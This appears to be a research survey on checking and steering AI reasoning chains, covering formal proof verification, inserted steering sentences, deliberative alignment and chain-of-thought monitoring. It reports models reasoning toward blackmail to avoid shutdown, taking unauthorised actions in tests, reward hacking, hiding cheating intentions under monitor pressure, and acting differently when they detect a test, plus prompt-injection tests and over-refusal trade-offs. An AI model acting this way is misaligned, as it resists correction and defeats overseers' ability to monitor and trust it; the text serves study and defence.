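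VeryTrace tries to prevent the translator from changing the premises to fit the reasoning chain. One model call lists the facts, assumptions and constraints in the question without seeing the chain, and a second call translates the chain. Compared with doing both at once, this raised success on a set of short planning problems from 88.4% to 94.7%, but lowered accuracy on family relations from 70.7% to 69.3%. The separation is incomplete because the second call also adds any new assumptions that the chain states. For example, if the chain assumed that only birds can fly, a language model would have to notice that the question never said so.

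In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. A model divides a proof into short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and checks each module separately. In one olympiad proof, an early result was that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later module treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set could contain 2 and −3, and the check caught the error.

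This method and a direct reading by the same model each found about 90% of the errors in 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, but the method raised fewer false alarms. In 100 research papers with known mistakes, it found more errors than direct reading did. These checks carry no formal guarantee, but they work even where Lean's libraries lack the necessary definitions, which is the case for much current research.

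### Valid steps that the prover cannot prove

Even a perfect translation is of little use if the prover can't prove or disprove it. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often provers fail, using 26,116 single steps from textbook solutions in mathematical analysis. Each step is given in formal notation with everything established before it. Each also has a known proof, so every failure means that the model didn't find a proof that exists. The table shows the share of 280 sampled steps that each model proved within eight attempts, along with its results on the 280 complete exercises from which the steps came.

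| Model | Single steps | Complete exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 35.7% | 4.3% |

Lean's standard automatic commands together proved only 11.2% of all the steps. The best models prove far more, but a program using them that treated every unproved step as invalid would still reject about one valid step in eight. An average exercise has almost nine steps, and if failures were independent, nine valid steps would all pass only 31% of the time.

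It is safer to reject a step only when the prover proves its negation, and to leave the others undecided. A program could pass the undecided steps to a step scorer. *ProofGap* describes SAFE, a system that uses both Lean proof results and a learned scorer to choose among finished solutions.

Formal tools can also help train the scorer. Another system, FoVer, uses them to label errors in reasoning steps automatically. These labels are reliable only if the formal statements accurately represent the original steps. If a translator silently corrected an invalid step, the step would be labeled valid, and the scorer would learn to accept the invalid inference.

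### Replacing the chain with a complete proof

AI systems in 2026 often write complete formal proofs, which is different from steering an informal chain. Lean checks every inference in a complete proof. The informal chain only helps find the proof, and its mistakes don't matter if Lean accepts the final proof.

Low scores on complete exercises in *ProofGap* do not contradict this, because each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues mention Delta-Prover, a system that uses a general-purpose model to break problems into parts and revise failed attempts. It proved 95.9% of the formal competition problems in miniF2F.

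A complete proof also reduces how much translation someone has to trust. Checking a 20-step chain one step at a time requires translating all 20 steps correctly, and small error rates compound as they do in the reasoning itself. With a complete proof, only the theorem and the definitions it uses have to match the question. But the proof may use different steps from the explanation the model gives the user, so it doesn't show that the explanation's steps are valid.

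The match between theorem and question still needs checking. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean can verify that a statement is well formed but not that it expresses what the user meant. The paper therefore also requires two language models from different developers to agree that the translation is faithful.

Published benchmarks contain many bad translations too. *Ground False* audits 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and reports that 28% were false and another 27% were not false but differed in meaning from the original problem. A system could correctly prove a statement in the second group without solving the original problem.

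## Redirecting chains that lead to harmful conduct

A reasoning chain can pass every formal check and still end in a plan to blackmail someone. Anthropic tests for this with a fictional scenario in which a model handles a company's email with the goal of serving American interests. The emails reveal that the company is about to shut the model down and that Kyle, an employee who could stop the shutdown, is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how models that choose blackmail often reason. In it, the model argues that the shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal, so it must prevent the shutdown, and that the most effective way is to use the affair as leverage.

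A strict translation of this chain would expose a missing premise. "This is the most effective way to reach my goal" implies "I should do it" only if nothing except the goal matters. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, so a proof checker will accept the argument even though the premise is wrong.

Real incidents seem to involve both bad reasoning and bad priorities. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better logic might help with motivated reasoning, which means arguing toward a conclusion one already wants. It would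 do little about the willingness to take harmful actions, because such an action may be the quickest way to finish a task.

### Adding a sentence to the chain

One way to redirect a chain is to write part of it. A program pauses the model, adds a sentence in the model's own voice, and lets the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives a simple rule for this. If r is the chain so far, v is the sentence to add and S is a list of trigger strings, then

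r ← [r, v] if r ends with a string in S

Otherwise the model continues undisturbed. The trigger can be the marker that opens or closes the chain, or a word such as "wait".

In the main safety experiment, the program inserted "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" at the start of each reasoning chain in three of DeepSeek's R1-style models. The researchers tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal.

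Without the inserted sentence, the models answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Inserting it raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. It also lowered the share of harmless questions answered, by less than 2 points (fewer than five questions) for the two larger models and by more for the smallest.

The sentence mentions neither harm nor refusal, so it gave the models no new information about which requests were dangerous. It probably cued a role in which they had already learned to refuse.

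A reminder in the prompt might have the same effect, so prompting is the useful comparison. On the 32-billion-parameter model, adding the sentence to a prompt that already asked for responsible behaviour raised refusals by about another 30 points. With the best combination, which used a prompt that put safety above other goals, the model refused about 75% of the harmful requests and answered about 95% of the harmless ones. This is close to GPT-4o's performance, but the model still answered about a quarter of the harmful requests.

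A second test, SEP, measures whether a model ignores instructions planted in its data. For example, a model summarising a web page should not obey a command hidden in it. Here the inserted sentence told the model to follow only the instructions in the task itself. The table shows how often each model ignored the planted instruction.

| Model | Original prompt | Inserted sentence | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
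|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

On average, inserting a sentence into the chain (45.2%) worked about as well on this test as adding a reminder to the prompt (44.6%), and doing both raised the average to 53.6%. With either prompt, the insertion changed the quality of the models' ordinary work by less than a point. The smallest model probably scored high because it is less capable and may fail to carry out a planted instruction even when it tries.

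### Early, late or at random

On XSTest, the sentence worked better at the start of the chain than in the middle or near the end. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that models rarely change their answer after the commitment boundary. Wording the sentence with "you are" worked about as well as "I am", so the effect may not depend on the model treating the sentence as its own.

In 2026, another group of researchers compared three ways of editing a chain while the model was writing it. Their settings included a blackmail scenario, tested with DeepSeek R1, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the expected outputs.

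- In targeted substitution, a program watches for warning words, such as "leverage" or "pressure" in the blackmail scenario. It cuts the chain at that point and puts a steering sentence there instead.
- In random insertion, the program adds the same steering text at random points without looking for anything.
- In resampling, the program watches for the same warning words but adds no text. It has the model rewrite the passage until the word is gone, for up to ten attempts.

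The researchers counted how often the final output showed the behaviour they wanted. Random insertion generally did best. Targeted substitution beat it only on reward hacking, perhaps because "cheat" or the name of a file of expected outputs is a more reliable warning sign than "pressure". Resampling was ineffective in every setting, even though it usually removed the warning word within one or two attempts.

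The random method inserted text about once every 150 words, or roughly ten times per chain without a cap on insertions. In the blackmail scenario, changing the average gap to 50 or 200 words made little difference.

Timing may still matter. The random method usually made every insertion the researchers allowed, while the targeted methods acted only when a warning word appeared. The randomly edited chains therefore often contained more steering text, and some of it probably came before the model had begun to plan blackmail. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have to give each method the same number of insertions.

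They also compared editing with prompting. For blackmail, they started from a request to "think step by step about what is ethically right here" and searched for better wording. Editing improved on the best prompt they found. But they ran each candidate prompt only about five times per round, so the search could easily have missed a better one. For example, a prompt that works 60% of the time will succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time.

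The failure of resampling conflicts with *Thought Branches*, in which Macar and colleagues found that handwritten edits had small and unstable effects on a model's decisions compared with resampling. However, they selected new passages that had a desired property, while the later experiments only required that certain words be absent. A reasoning chain can easily include a plan to use the affair without the word "leverage".

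An inserted sentence can work even when it is false. One model in the same experiments had learned to add type hints (notes about kinds of data) to its code whenever it recognised a test. In this case, the model detected a clue in the prompt that it was being tested. When the program replaced the words "Wait, but" with a statement that this was clearly not a test, the model accepted the statement and left out the hints. Such edits may help researchers see how a model behaves when it concludes that it is not being tested, but a successful edit does not show that the reasoning improved.

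### Feedback from outside the model

A fixed sentence stays the same whatever the model plans, so *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the chain at words such as "wait" and asks a person or a second model for feedback. The reviewer judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and whether it has reached an answer, then tells the model to continue, stop, change direction or improve a step. The program puts this feedback inside special markers so that the model can tell it from its own text, and ends the chain after ten rounds.

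With a second model as the reviewer, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 73.9% of AIME 2024 problems, up from 40.0%, with a token cap of about 8,000. The reviewer solved only 16.7% by itself, so it was probably not just supplying answers. The paper's headline claim is an 81% reduction in length compared with QwQ-32B, but its main table implies 71%.

The model needed training to use the feedback. Without that training, its accuracy was 33.8%, lower than with no feedback. An arbitrary comment in the middle of a calculation may distract the model, whereas the general reminders on XSTest worked without training.

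These experiments mostly measure accuracy and length, and neither of the reviewer's two criteria covers harm. But a developer could add a criterion for harm, and the same pause would let a reviewer stop a plan before the model acts on it. People spent an average of 27 seconds giving feedback on each problem in a sample from AIME 2024. Human review at that pace is practical for a few risky decisions, but an agent that works for hours would need a second model to do most of the reviewing.

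### Training a model to reason about rules

Inserted text works only while someone keeps inserting it, but developers can instead train a model to consider the right things without help. In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written safety rules and how to apply them in its reasoning chain.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives the relevant rules along with each request and writes a chain that applies them. A judge model with access to the rules discards the poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the remaining chains and answers, so the model has to recall the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules. The judge in this stage does not see the chain, so the training does not directly reward the model for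 making the chain look good.

OpenAI found that this training made models better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Some unsafe behaviour remained, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model, the model before this training.

Kutasov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for blackmail. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools to act on its own. They think the model treated an unfamiliar kind of situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in fiction. In one test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because a different name would weaken the link to the character that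 safety training had shaped.

To correct the behaviour, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
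| The same, with more reflection on ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reflection on ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set had about 10,000 examples of the model declining to do something very similar to the harmful acts in the test. Training on it had surprisingly little effect. For the second set, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the examples, for instance to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it.

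In the advice set, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model advised the user on what to do. Claude wrote these examples in several steps, the last of which was to rewrite each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%.

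Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. The first two training sets support this, since the model resisted temptation in both. But the extra instruction could also have changed the model's other actions, such as how often it reported a problem or deferred to a person. The rewriting step may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A stricter test would keep every decision the same and replace the reasons with irrelevant text of equal length.

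The "reasoning" in these examples was an explanation addressed to the user. The researchers had turned off the separate reasoning chain, so they did not train it directly. Training on the advice set still changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail scenario. In one case, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercion and a violation of privacy, and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leadership had approved it.

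The researchers also trained a model on documents instead of conversations, using texts about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave well. None of these documents targeted the test scenarios. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models that started with such training kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

### How far the training carries over

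Low scores on three scenarios do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. Training on situations like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the least misaligned behaviour. Anthropic similarly trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

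Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Haiku 4.5 and all later Claude models up to May 2026 never chose blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 did in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5's result is weak evidence because Anthropic also trained it on similar scenarios. Later models did not get that training, but Anthropic had published the blackmail scenario in 2025, so their training data may have included it.

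Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The summer's incidents fit this view. At least one involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed after adopting the new training methods.

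In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

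These findings are compatible with Lindsey's. Each method targeted a problem that researchers could already measure, and the further tests measured the same problem in new settings. A method can pass such tests without preventing a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to measure.

### Penalising what the model writes

A more direct approach is to penalise a model during training whenever its chain mentions a harmful plan. The main objection is that the model may stop mentioning the plan but still carry it out.

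Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass, and a model can always pass them by cheating. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. A monitor subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning chain contains a stated intention to cheat. Cheating openly then earns 0.5 and honest work earns an average of 0.3, but cheating without stating the intention earns 1, so training will favour it.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a monitor that read a model's chain was much better at detecting reward hacking than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, light pressure improved the model's conduct. Under stronger pressure, the model continued to cheat but its chain no longer revealed the intention, which made the cheating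 harder to detect.

Other researchers later penalised particular words in the chain and found that models substituted different words but solved the task the same way. Similarly, in the resampling experiments, which involved no training, removing words such as "leverage" did not prevent blackmail.

The usual way to lower the risk of training chains to look safe is to judge only the answer, as deliberative alignment does in its second stage, but this doesn't eliminate the risk. Later tests found that rewarding answers for looking safe can also make chains look safe, partly because the same model writes both. A chain that mentions no harmful plan also tends to be followed by an answer that mentions none, so training that rewards such answers can reinforce such chains too.

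A second reply is that difficult plans require written reasoning, so a model cannot hide them without becoming less capable. This argument was more reassuring when models depended more on their chains. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chains of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that examine hidden states, although it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

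Inserting text into a chain gives the model no incentive to hide its reasoning, because it leaves the weights unchanged and gives no reward. However, it complicates monitoring. If a program adds a sentence about honesty, that sentence isn't evidence that the model intends to be honest, so monitoring requires a record of which sentences the program wrote. Developers who later trained on the edited chains would also have to check that the model had learned to act honestly as well as to write the sentence.

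### Refusals of harmless requests

A small rise in the refusal rate for harmless requests can produce far more needless refusals than useful ones. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that an inserted sentence raises refusals by 40 points for harmful requests and 2 points for harmless ones. The model would refuse four more harmful requests and about 200 more harmless ones. The second figure is an overestimate for ordinary use, because the harmless questions in XSTest are designed to resemble dangerous ones. But even an increase of 0.04 points for harmless requests would produce as many needless refusals as useful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the four harmful answers would have done.

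In the Thinking Intervention experiments, inserting longer, more detailed safety instructions increased refusals of harmful requests but also of harmless ones. This trade-off is not fixed, since deliberative alignment increased refusals of harmful requests while reducing refusals of harmless ones, but it required training the model.

Most companies do not let users write in the reasoning chains of their closed models, so the people who could benefit from insertion often cannot use it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* advises these companies to be careful about allowing it, because attackers could use the same access to insert text that bypasses a model's safety training.
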